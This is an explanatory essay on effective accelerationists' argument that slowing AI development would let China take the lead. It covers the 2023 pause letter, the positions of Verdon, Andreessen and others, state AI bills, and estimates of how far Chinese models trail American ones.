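# Effective accelerationists' argument that slowing AI hands victory to China

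## Who are the effective accelerationists, and what did the 2023 pause letter ask for?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is an online movement whose members want technology, especially artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible. It started on Twitter in 2022, partly to mock effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Since 2023, people in and around e/acc have opposed proposals to slow AI down. One of their arguments, the China argument, is that if the United States slows, China will take the lead, and that this would be worse than the risks a slowdown could reduce.

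The argument is aimed at safety advocates, who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want it slowed, regulated or made safe first. Many of them most fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. The quarrel became public in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. By then e/acc was almost a year old, and its founders had already published a statement of their beliefs that hardly mentioned China.

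### A creed taken from physics

In July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, both pseudonyms, set out the creed in point form in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the idea that matter under a steady flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and disperse more of that energy. They treat this as a general tendency of the universe, and life as one case of it, because organisms capture energy, turn it into entropy and copy themselves. Intelligence, they argue, speeds up the process because creatures that spot patterns find resources sooner. They describe firms and states as larger organisms with people for cells, and a market that moves money towards the useful ones as a form of intelligence.

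The step from there to policy rests on a result in population genetics, Fisher's fundamental theorem. As the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* put it, average fitness in a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness:

d(average fitness)/dt ∝ Var(fitness)

If every member of a population is equally fit, the variance in fitness is zero and selection has no effect. Jezos and bayeslord apply this to companies and technologies, arguing that regulation makes them more alike and so slows adaptation. They also argue that regulators rely on models simple enough for people to follow, while society is chaotic and only partly visible, and that an error at the top of a hierarchy spreads to everything below. They conclude that it is better to find out through the market what a new technology is good for.

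The argument from physics is weaker than it appears. Fisher's theorem describes what natural selection does with heritable differences, and "fitness" in it means success at reproducing, which need not be good for anybody. A tendency of the universe is also not a reason to help it along. A reader illustrated this under the post with a doctor who leaves a cancer patient untreated because the universe wills her nutrients back into the soil. The case for markets over planners is the better part of the creed and doesn't depend on the thermodynamics, but it has a gap where AI is concerned. It relies on trial and error, which works when people survive the errors, and nobody would get a second try after a loss of control.

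China appears once, as a "CCP-style panopticon" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party), a state that could watch everything and would still fail to steer its society well. Taken at face value, this is hard to reconcile with the later China argument, because a country that suppresses variance ought to fall behind. Jezos and bayeslord limit the claim to "sufficiently long timescales", so a top-down rival could still win a short race. But they are loyal to intelligence in general, biological or not, and give no nation a special role in its growth.

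### Founders, allies and outsiders

Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and founded Extropic, an AI hardware startup. Forbes publicly identified him in December 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported. Another founder of e/acc writes as Bayeslord, and a newsletter that introduced the movement in May 2022 had two other pseudonymous authors. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's essay in The New Atlantis, traces the movement's launch to a tweet from the Jezos account that same month, which Verdon has since admitted was a bit of a "shitpost". The tweet found an audience among technologists who thought their industry had grown timid.

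Adherents call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, or "doomers". Not all adherents reject safety work. Bayeslord has written that e/acc regards alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) as valuable engineering but objects to being guided by fear.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) has no membership roll. According to Studio Dirt, the movement calls itself leaderless, and Verdon is its most recognisable figure. That had not changed much by 2026, when the physicist Hsu interviewed him as the movement's founder in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, which closed with a debate about a pause. For most others, the only visible sign of allegiance is an "e/acc" tag on a social media profile, like the one Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, added to his.

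So did Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who matters far more to the China argument than anyone except perhaps Verdon. He is best described as an ally. Early in 2023 he told Verdon and Bayeslord he was "not sure" he counted as a full effective accelerationist. He then summarized the creed as he saw it, saying that society needs more growth and more technology and should pursue them as hard as it can, and Verdon agreed with the summary.

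Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, belongs to neither group, but his name comes up constantly in this dispute. In 2019, he and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, launched "progress studies", an effort to learn what makes societies richer and more inventive. Asparouhova treats it as a separate tribe from e/acc. Cowen opposed the pause letter promptly and persistently. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, wrote in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that Cowen felt like "the de facto opposition leader". Cowen objected as an economist who distrusts Congress and did not rely on e/acc's claims about the will of the universe.

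### What they talked about before the letter

Andreessen spoke with Verdon and Bayeslord on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms, a few weeks before the letter appeared. Amjad Masad, head of the coding company Replit, asked many of the questions. A volunteer typed up the conversation as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* ("pmarca" is Andreessen's handle) and paraphrased parts of it, so the general argument is clear enough, but the transcript is at best a rough guide to the exact wording.

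Andreessen complained about stagnation. He recalled that people fifty years ago worried about too much change, and said that too little had followed. When the economy stops growing, he argued, politics becomes a fight over how to divide a fixed amount of wealth. He also thought that people who block things had wrongly received the moral credit, and he blamed the precautionary principle, which treats a new technology as harmful until someone shows otherwise.

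Verdon argued that the wish to decelerate is also a wish to rule, because a slow, uniform system is easier to govern than a varied, fast-moving one. He granted that more variance brings more potential for harm as well as gain, but thought the gain worth the risk. Bayeslord traced the movement's alarm to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", and summarised it as recommending global surveillance and world government. That summary is harsher than the paper, in which Bostrom asks what stability would require if some future invention made civilisation easy to destroy. Andreessen warned against scribblers and the governments that back them, citing Lenin, whom he described as a crank nobody read for decades until the German government put him on a train to Russia with money.

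All this is a theory about what safety advocates want. Even if it were true of all of them, it would have no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, a question the speakers mostly dismissed.

Verdon discussed China mainly in relation to COVID policy and the supply of chips. He used its COVID policy as an example of top-down rule, with one decision for the whole country. American states each tried something different and, he said, found a better balance sooner, though he gave no figures. On chips, he said that China has a monopoly on certain metals and that America would be "screwed" if China invaded Taiwan before the United States had built enough chip factories. He added that the West could lose its leverage through the alleged theft of designs from ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the most advanced chips. In the same answer, he accused effective altruists of looking for the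 same weak points in order to regulate them. He proposed new kinds of hardware outside the existing supply chain, which would suit his interests as the founder of a hardware startup.

The worry about China in the transcript was about depending on fragile suppliers. Nobody in it argues that a slower America would lose an AI race. Andreessen gave that idea much more prominence in a June 2023 essay, after the letter.

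### The request, term by term

In the letter, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that same month. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to "include all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the institute wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium."

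All other AI work could continue, including sales of existing systems, and the Future of Life Institute wanted research to continue on making those systems more accurate, transparent and reliable. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published on 31 March, described the targets as "a very small pool of actors". To explain what "more powerful than GPT-4" means for a model that does not exist yet, the page pointed to the total computation in a training run, which it said most researchers regard as a good proxy for the power of the result. A pause could therefore apply to runs above some threshold. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check, while governments worked on regulators, liability law and a way to track large pools of computing power.

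The letter asked for a pause of at least six months. It also said that developers should build powerful AI only once there is confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and it set no date for meeting that condition. Mowshowitz was glad the letter existed but thought this standard "not so far from a de facto ban". Cowen made the same point in Marginal Revolution's *The permanent pause?* (2023), where he asked how long it was supposed to take and cited the old Washington saying that nothing is so permanent as the temporary. That was a fair reading of the text, and it matters a good deal for the China argument. A six-month halt would shorten the leader's lead (the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do today) by at most about six months, which the institute said was too short for others to catch up. An open-ended halt could eliminate the lead entirely.

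The words "all key actors" got much less attention. The letter mentions no country, but Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, responded as if the institute had addressed only one side. In *The Sky Is Not Falling*, he urged "the United States and its allies" to press on with AI research rather than pause and allow "China to gain an advantage". Cowen's post brought up America's responsibility to stay ahead of hostile foreign powers, and a few days later Cowen (2023) warned in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* that a slowdown would damage US national security.

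A slowdown can be unilateral, undertaken by one country, or joint, meaning that rival countries agree to it and can check it. The China argument, if it works at all, works directly against a unilateral slowdown. To work against a joint one, it also needs the premise that China would refuse or cheat. Castro left that premise unstated, but the technology investor Daniel Petre did state it. He asked whether anyone really thought the Chinese would stop if OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all did, a remark that Meyer (2023) repeated from the Australian press in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*. Some critics reported the letter's terms accurately and were still unpersuaded. Reason's *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* quoted both "all key actors" and "public and verifiable" under a headline that called the idea bad and unworkable.

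The critics read the text carelessly, but its gaps left room for their criticism. The institute did not say who the key actors were, how anyone would verify a pause in another country, or what would persuade Beijing to negotiate. Mowshowitz estimated that at most four organisations could train anything beyond GPT-4 in the following six months, and the ones he discussed were OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the spring of 2023, a pause by all key actors would therefore have looked nearly identical to a pause by American companies. The difference would have appeared later, when Chinese labs reached the same threshold and either stopped or continued.

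China was also only one of the five complaints about the letter that Meyer counted. Others were that the signatories were hyping AI and that they ignored the harm it was already doing. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the complaint closest to e/acc's thinking. He pointed out that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and called that prospect anti-competitive and a terrible precedent.

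### What happened next

The letter is dated 22 March but became news on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Someone had shared the text before the embargo ended, and pranksters added false names to the list. The Future of Life Institute's press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) reported that the count had passed 30,000 by September. It also listed developments since the letter, including hearings in Congress, emergency White House meetings and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law.

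Meyer noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had barely responded a day after the launch. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he was correcting an early version of the letter, which had described GPT-5 as already in training, rather than agreeing to stop. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, told Albergotti (2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one. That discussion took place, but no leading lab had paused when the six months ran out on 22 September 2023.

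## What do Verdon, Andreessen and their allies say about China?

The letter's six months ran out without a pause, but people went on using the China argument, first against the letter and later against much milder proposals. The argument needs three premises:

1. China will not slow down if America does.
2. China would then take the lead.
3. A Chinese lead is worse than the risks a slowdown would reduce.

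The argument needs all three premises to hold. If China would slow down too, America needn't choose between safety and its lead. If America is far enough ahead, it can slow down for a while and stay in front. And if uncontrolled AI would be worse than a Chinese victory, slowing down may be right even if America loses its lead. People who make the argument seldom spell this out, and they don't all assert the same premises.

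### Cowen's warning

Cowen first posted his version of the argument on his blog on 27 March, before the letter made the news. In the essay, *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he asked whether America should wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, in which AI systems would still need aligning, but with China's intentions. In support of the first premise, he thought international cooperation was not an option because governments could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. He also hoped that AI would extend American hegemony a little longer.

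Most of Cowen's essay argues for "radical agnosticism". Cowen argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, so any specific forecast about AI, including extinction, is unlikely to come true. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, objected in For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* that Cowen had also called recent AI progress unpredictable, and that the people who did predict it were the ones now worried. Another problem is that if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can foresee the effects of a Chinese lead or a longer American one either. Cowen could reply that history is a better guide to great powers than to AI, but then he would no longer be agnostic about everything.

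In April, in Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of an AI pause* (2023), he also asked what Israel or Japan would do if the United States, their most important ally, stopped work, and suggested that more countries might build GPT-like models of their own. This is a problem for a long pause but much less of one for a six-month pause, because few organisations at the time could have trained anything beyond GPT-4.

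### Andreessen's "single greatest risk"

Cowen gave China only a few lines, but Andreessen (2023) made it the climax of his case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June. The essay goes through five common fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality and help bad people do bad things. Andreessen rejects the first four but accepts the fifth, which he proposes to deal with through existing criminal law and the use of AI for defence. He then adds what he calls the "single greatest risk of AI", which is that China achieves global dominance in it and the West does not.

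His first reason is that the Chinese Communist Party, he writes, sees AI as a means of controlling its population, "full stop". His second is that it means to spread that system abroad wherever it supplies 5G networks, lends money through the Belt and Road programme of overseas infrastructure, or offers consumer apps such as TikTok. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (Mollman, 2023) covers remarks he made on Joe Rogan's podcast that July. Andreessen said that presidents and prime ministers hear that Chinese equipment will make their populations easier to control, and that plenty of leaders find this attractive. His example was security cameras that pick out people walking down the street, a field in which he said Chinese companies lead the world.

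The surveillance is real, though "full stop" is wrong. The 2017 Chinese government plan that Andreessen links to lists social stability among AI's uses, but it is largely a plan for industry, science and economic growth. A bigger problem is that China already had the technology in his example. It could sell cameras without overtaking OpenAI, and would still be able to if OpenAI moved faster. A government that wants to watch its citizens will buy from whoever sells the equipment, so American companies could displace the Chinese ones only by selling the same thing.

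Andreessen asserts the third of the three premises and takes the other two for granted. His passage on China does not discuss how far behind Chinese labs were, or whether Beijing might accept limits. Even the third is easy for him to assert, because he has already put the risk of losing control of AI at roughly zero. He writes that AI is mathematics and code, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. A reader who gives loss of control a serious probability has to weigh it against the risk of a Chinese victory, which Andreessen does not do.

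His remedy has five parts. Big companies should build AI as fast as they can, without rules that shield them from competition. Startups should do the same, without government help. Open-source AI should face no barriers. Governments and companies should use AI to strengthen society's defences. The private sector, scientists and governments should work together to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance", eventually including inside China. He takes his slogan, "We win, they lose", from Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union.

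The plan is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's argument against bans earlier in the essay. He says there that AI is "like air", that anyone can learn to build it from free courses, and that only a world government watching every computer could stop it. If so, it is hard to see how any country could dominate AI. He could answer that the knowledge spreads freely but the best systems still take enormous amounts of money and chips. That's plausible, but it weakens his case against the pause letter, which applied only to the biggest training runs. Governments can watch a few giant data centres without watching everybody's laptop. The Reagan comparison is also incomplete, since Reagan signed a treaty with Moscow in 1987 that abolished a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other.

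### Verdon on adversaries

Verdon's view of the pause letter is known from later interviews. In December 2023, soon after Forbes identified him, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that foreign adversaries had amplified many of today's ideologies (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He added, calling the idea "more conspiratorial", that the ideology of slowing down "serves our adversaries more than it serves us". He didn't name China in the passage. His example was Germany, where green movements got nuclear power plants closed, which he said made the country depend on Russia for oil.

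He gave no instance of a foreign government promoting fear of AI. The tactic does exist. In 2018, staff of the US House science committee documented Russian accounts that posed as Americans and posted about pipelines and fracking. But a claim about AI needs its own evidence, and the pause letter's origin is known. If a foreign government did help promote the letter, that would show what the government wanted, but the signatories could still be right about the danger.

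The German comparison fits Cowen's worry about temporary measures fairly well. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government ordered its oldest reactors offline for three months, but they never restarted, and the last German reactors closed in April 2023. The link to Russia is much weaker. Power stations burn hardly any oil. Gas is a more plausible link, but Germany had bought Soviet gas since the 1970s and used most of it for heating and industry. The closures may have made Russian gas harder to give up in 2022, but the dependence predates them. Germany also acted alone, which the Future of Life Institute had not asked America to do.

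By 2026 Verdon was more explicit about the first two premises. During Verdon's interview with Hsu, the filmmaker John Greer asked whether he would want China to pause if America did. Verdon answered that even if the two countries made a deal, "secretly they wouldn't pause", because there was too much to gain. "They" could mean the Chinese or both governments, and the reason he gave applies to both. He offered no evidence about Beijing specifically. When Hsu imagined one region slowing AI while another left it unrestrained, Verdon agreed that the slow region would fade out.

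Verdon disagrees most with Andreessen on the third premise. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capabilities, because a company or country that is far ahead can predict and dominate the rest. He wants capabilities spread as evenly as possible. Taken literally, this is an objection to a large American lead as much as to a Chinese one, so it conflicts with Andreessen's goal of "absolute global dominance". The two men still agree that America should not slow down.

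### Open competition or a secured national effort

Verdon told Fridman that he disagreed with people who want America to close off its best AI because they fear China. He said America's strength "is its variance" and that free markets find useful technologies much faster than central control does, so a country that closed AI off would give up its main advantage over its rivals. This argument applies e/acc's general case for variety to foreign policy. He also drew an analogy with quantum computers, which spread information over many parts so that one fault can't destroy it. He thinks power over AI should be spread out in the same way, since anyone who corrupts the few people at the top of a hierarchy controls the whole of it.

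Verdon's example was OpenAI, whose board had dismissed Altman a few weeks earlier and then taken him back. He blamed the ideology of slowing down. This was his interpretation, as the board's stated complaint was that Altman had not been candid with it. Still, the episode shows how much a handful of people could put at risk.

Aschenbrenner drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the rivalry with China. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, which he discussed in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027 and soon afterwards to give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage. He argued that American labs guarded their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could easily steal them. He wanted much tighter security at the labs, and he expected the US government eventually to run the work itself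 through "The Project", his name for an effort similar to the Manhattan Project. Unlike Andreessen, he took loss of control seriously, and he wanted a long lead over China partly so that America could slow down at the right moment to work on safety.

Verdon argues that national AI projects make the rivalry more dangerous. He told Hsu that if each country merges its labs with the state, each will end up with a single immensely powerful AI, and a contest between those AIs could lead to major wars. He thinks nobody would have a reason to fight on that scale if there were many smaller systems controlled by many different parties. He gave no historical example to support this, and a world with many armed parties has not always been peaceful.

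Verdon and Aschenbrenner disagree partly because Verdon is talking about how fast a country makes discoveries, while Aschenbrenner is talking about how long it keeps them to itself. A country can make discoveries quickly and still fail to protect them. Their remedies are partly compatible, because private companies already compete fiercely while keeping their best models secret. The main conflict is over open-weight models, which anyone can download, including people in China.

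Andreessen's business partner takes Verdon's side in stronger language. *Ben Horowitz* (2026), on the site of their firm, a16z, accuses the Biden administration of having "played Manhattan Project with closed models" while Chinese developers took over open-source AI. He argues that keeping secrets was always a delusion because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals, which insinuates that these employees are disloyal without citing a case of theft. His account of Biden's policy is also doubtful, since Biden's Commerce Department recommended in July 2024 against restricting open-weight models for the time being.

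### From the pause to state laws

Andreessen noticed early how well the argument worked on politicians. He told Rogan, as Mollman reported, that he could have two different conversations with the "exact same person" in Washington. In the first, the government hates the technology companies and wants to damage them. Once somebody mentions China and the "new cold war", the same official wants American AI companies to succeed. This is Andreessen's own account of private meetings, but he had little reason to make it up, and it helps explain why people kept making the argument in places where nobody was proposing a pause.

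The first big fight was over California's SB 1047, which passed the legislature in August 2024. Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued over catastrophic harm. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, chiefly on behalf of startups and open-source developers. OpenAI opposed it in a letter that argued for leaving the subject to Washington, citing American competitiveness and national security. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September for a different reason, that it singled out models by cost and size rather than by how risky their uses were. That December, Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* brought up the veto, Aschenbrenner's essays and the prospect of an arms race with China.

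The China argument applies less well to a bill like SB 1047, which would have let training continue, than to a pause. For such a bill, the second premise depends on how many weeks or months of the lead compliance would use up. Opponents who cite China should estimate that loss rather than just say "we must beat China." Their stronger argument is about fifty states with fifty sets of rules, which would be hardest on companies without large legal departments. But a single federal law, even a strict one, would solve that problem.

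In 2025 the campaign turned to stopping states from regulating AI. Semafor's *The US must win the AI race* (2025) reports that in April Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said of the race with China that "we must win". He wanted companies to concentrate on growth rather than hold back over possible harmful uses, and cited WhatsApp's popularity in India as proof that people will choose American products if they are the best. The House of Representatives then passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In August Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, which promised to oppose policies that would let China gain superiority in AI. In a December executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and described a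 race with adversaries for supremacy.

In January 2026, Andreessen again discussed China's progress and America's fragmented regulation together, in a16z's *Marc Andreessen’s 2026 Outlook* (2026). In February, in The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen* (2026), he described AI as a two-horse race, noted that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek build competitive models at a fraction of American costs, and blamed regulation for most of the slowdown in productivity growth since 1971. DeepSeek is an awkward example for him because it became competitive under regulation. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer chatbots to the public. Those rules are mostly about what a chatbot may say, though, and rules about training might slow companies more.

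### Whose interests does the argument serve?

Andreessen invests in AI companies, and the policy he recommends for beating China would make many of them more valuable. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, asked why America couldn't thwart China's plans without also enriching Andreessen. He pointed out that Andreessen questions the motives of AI's critics but never his own. Verdon has a smaller stake of the same kind through his hardware company, Extropic, which had raised about $14 million by the end of 2023 and could gain customers as more people build AI.

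The accelerationists make a similar charge against the other side. Andreessen borrows a story economists tell about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned for a ban on alcohol and bootleggers grew rich from it. In AI, he says, the Baptists are the people who believe in the danger, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" but, he says, left them bigger. Verdon warned Fridman of a government-backed AI cartel. Cowen's argument doesn't depend on anyone having selfish motives. He wrote in Marginal Revolution that a six-month pause would do the most harm to a small company that has no product yet. The pause proposed in the letter would not have affected most such companies,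 though, because few of them were training anything larger than GPT-4.

Andreessen goes further and counts paid safety researchers among the bootleggers. By that standard, an investor who argues for deregulation is also a bootlegger. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gives for people "paid to attack AI" and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits and some causes for concern.

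The capture theory predicts that the biggest AI companies will ask for regulation. Altman did in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. But when California considered a bill to regulate AI a year later, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic cautiously supported it after it was amended, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that California should probably pass it.

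## Would slowing down let China catch up?

The premise that China would take the lead if America slowed down is the easiest of the three to check, because several groups now measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. Safety advocates had a good argument against it in the spring of 2023, but much of that argument is now out of date.

### The replies of 2023

The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up. Mowshowitz added in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that the leaders would not even lose the full six months. OpenAI and Google could keep collecting data, fine-tuning their existing models and connecting them to other software. OpenAI could use the computers meant for GPT-5 on GPT-4 in the meantime, and GPT-5 would benefit from almost six months of better methods once its training began. If a six-month pause did cut into OpenAI's lead,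 he wrote, "the lead wasn't worth much." He thought a longer pause was a different matter.

*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), published in Foreign Affairs that June, argued that America could regulate AI without losing its lead because China was much weaker than it looked. Chinese researchers had told the authors that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind, and Baidu had launched its answer to ChatGPT with prerecorded demonstrations. The article also gave reasons to expect the gap to last. Chinese labs mostly reworked research published abroad. They also depended on American chips, which the authors found were used for 17 Chinese models, while three used Chinese chips. And the labs had to satisfy the censors. One chief executive joked that Chinese models aren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest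 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that it was 130 days behind. He takes the day a model's weights became public and looks back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well. DeepSeek also seems to have been frugal. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the computation used to train R1 at about a tenth of that for OpenAI's o1, though the o1 figure is a "speculative guesstimate". (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the progress of AI.)

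The Future of Life Institute was probably right about 2023. Baidu did not even claim to have matched GPT-4 until that October, after the pause would have ended. By the time of R1, a six-month halt would have been long enough for DeepSeek to catch up. The estimate that China was two or three years behind has held up less well. Epoch AI finds, on its own index of general capability, that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. But Toner and her co-authors were right that China was following, since every model that has led Epoch's index in those years was American.

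### A two-year lead and a three-month lead

Scott Alexander set out the arithmetic of a pause in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), his summary of a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous. One proposal was a "surgical pause", which the leader would save for the moment just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have the most advanced models to study. Suppose the West reaches that point and China is two years away. The West could then stop for 1.9999 years, spend the time on safety and still get there first. In general:

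lead left = lead at the start − length of the pause

Alexander recognized that perhaps nobody will know how long the lead is or when the dangerous moment has come. Supporters of the idea therefore advised caution about both.

The same calculation gives a very different result with current figures. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By Raschka's count, it was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, so the longest safe pause would be about three months. A six-month pause would leave China about three months ahead.

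The lead is a little longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI, compared models in October on an index of hacking and defence skills. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between a closed model from March (157) and one from April (162), while the leading models had reached 171. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. A six-month pause would use up nearly all of this six-to-seven-month lead.

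The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on short tasks an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

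### What the measurements miss

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as capable as Chinese models are now, but Alexander's calculation depends on how long China would take to reach America's current level. The two are equal only if both countries advance at the same pace. In July, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. On the first measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about four to five months behind. On the second, the leading Chinese labs would need nearly nine months from the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April to match it.

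Nine months now looks too long. By early November, seven months after that announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the index Raschka uses. Epoch scores Fable 5.1 above scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview, which suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro has at least caught up with Mythos Preview, though the comparison is rough because it mixes two indexes.

Unreleased models matter more, because they can make the American lead larger than it looks. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. In *GLM-5.3* (2026), he calls it "very, very likely" that the American companies have far better models in house. If they typically wait two months longer than their Chinese rivals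 to release a model, a three-month gap between public models means a real gap of five months.

Chinese labs can hold models back too. Raschka dates a model from when its weights become public, but Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* on 23 October that Moonshot was already selling access to the model. The weights followed 12 days later. A Chinese company might also have a better model that it never publishes.

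Test scores can also understate how far behind the follower is. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private ones, which are harder to train for. Even if China had an equally good model, it could run far fewer copies because it has much less hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

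Allowing for all this, the American lead is probably between three and nine months. A six-month pause by America alone would use up most or all of it, so safety advocates can no longer give the answer they gave in 2023.

Milder measures would do less to close the gap. A rule that delays a model's release but lets its developer keep training the next one loses the developer customers and revenue, though it has little effect on what the developer can do internally. A rule that slowed American progress by 10 per cent would shrink the American lead by about five weeks a year if China kept its pace. At that rate, even a three-month lead would last two and a half years.

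### Would China keep its pace?

Alexander's sum has America standing still during the pause while China works at full speed. Both assumptions can be relaxed. Let *a* be the progress America still makes in each month of the pause, and *c* the progress China makes, both measured in months of normal progress:

lead left = lead at the start − (*c* − *a*) × length of the pause

Setting *c* to 1 and *a* to 0 gives Alexander's version. If China slowed to three quarters of its pace and America slowed to one quarter, a six-month pause would shorten America's lead by three months instead of six. Much of the dispute is about these two numbers, which nobody has measured. Mowshowitz's list of work that could continue supports a higher *a*. Nora Belrose, an opponent of a pause whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, argued that researchers would move to countries without a pause and that governments there would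 invest more in the hope of leaping ahead, both of which would raise *c*.

Export controls are the main tool for keeping *c* down. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The pause proposals that Alexander summarised would have gone further, denying chips to any country that did not take part. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as two prominent Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. It thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of the controls and because China will struggle to make enough chips of its own.

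Export controls have a mixed record. Chinese labs have stayed within months of the leaders despite them, and Epoch notes that these labs can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen the Chinese system of incentives, because dependence on foreign technology drives it. That is a serious objection to relying on controls for a decade. It is a weaker objection to relying on them during a pause of a few months, because even a more motivated China could not build a chip factory in that time.

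American companies could also keep building data centres during a pause and come out of it with far more computing power. That would win back some of the lost lead, but Alexander lists the buildup among the drawbacks of a pause, because AI would then improve in one large jump instead of in steps that people can study.

### Learning from the leader

Toner, Xiao and Ding compared Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. Followers save effort partly by copying ideas. After OpenAI showed with o1 that a model could be trained to reason, several other labs did the same within months. Followers also train their own models on the answers of better ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a lab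 needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

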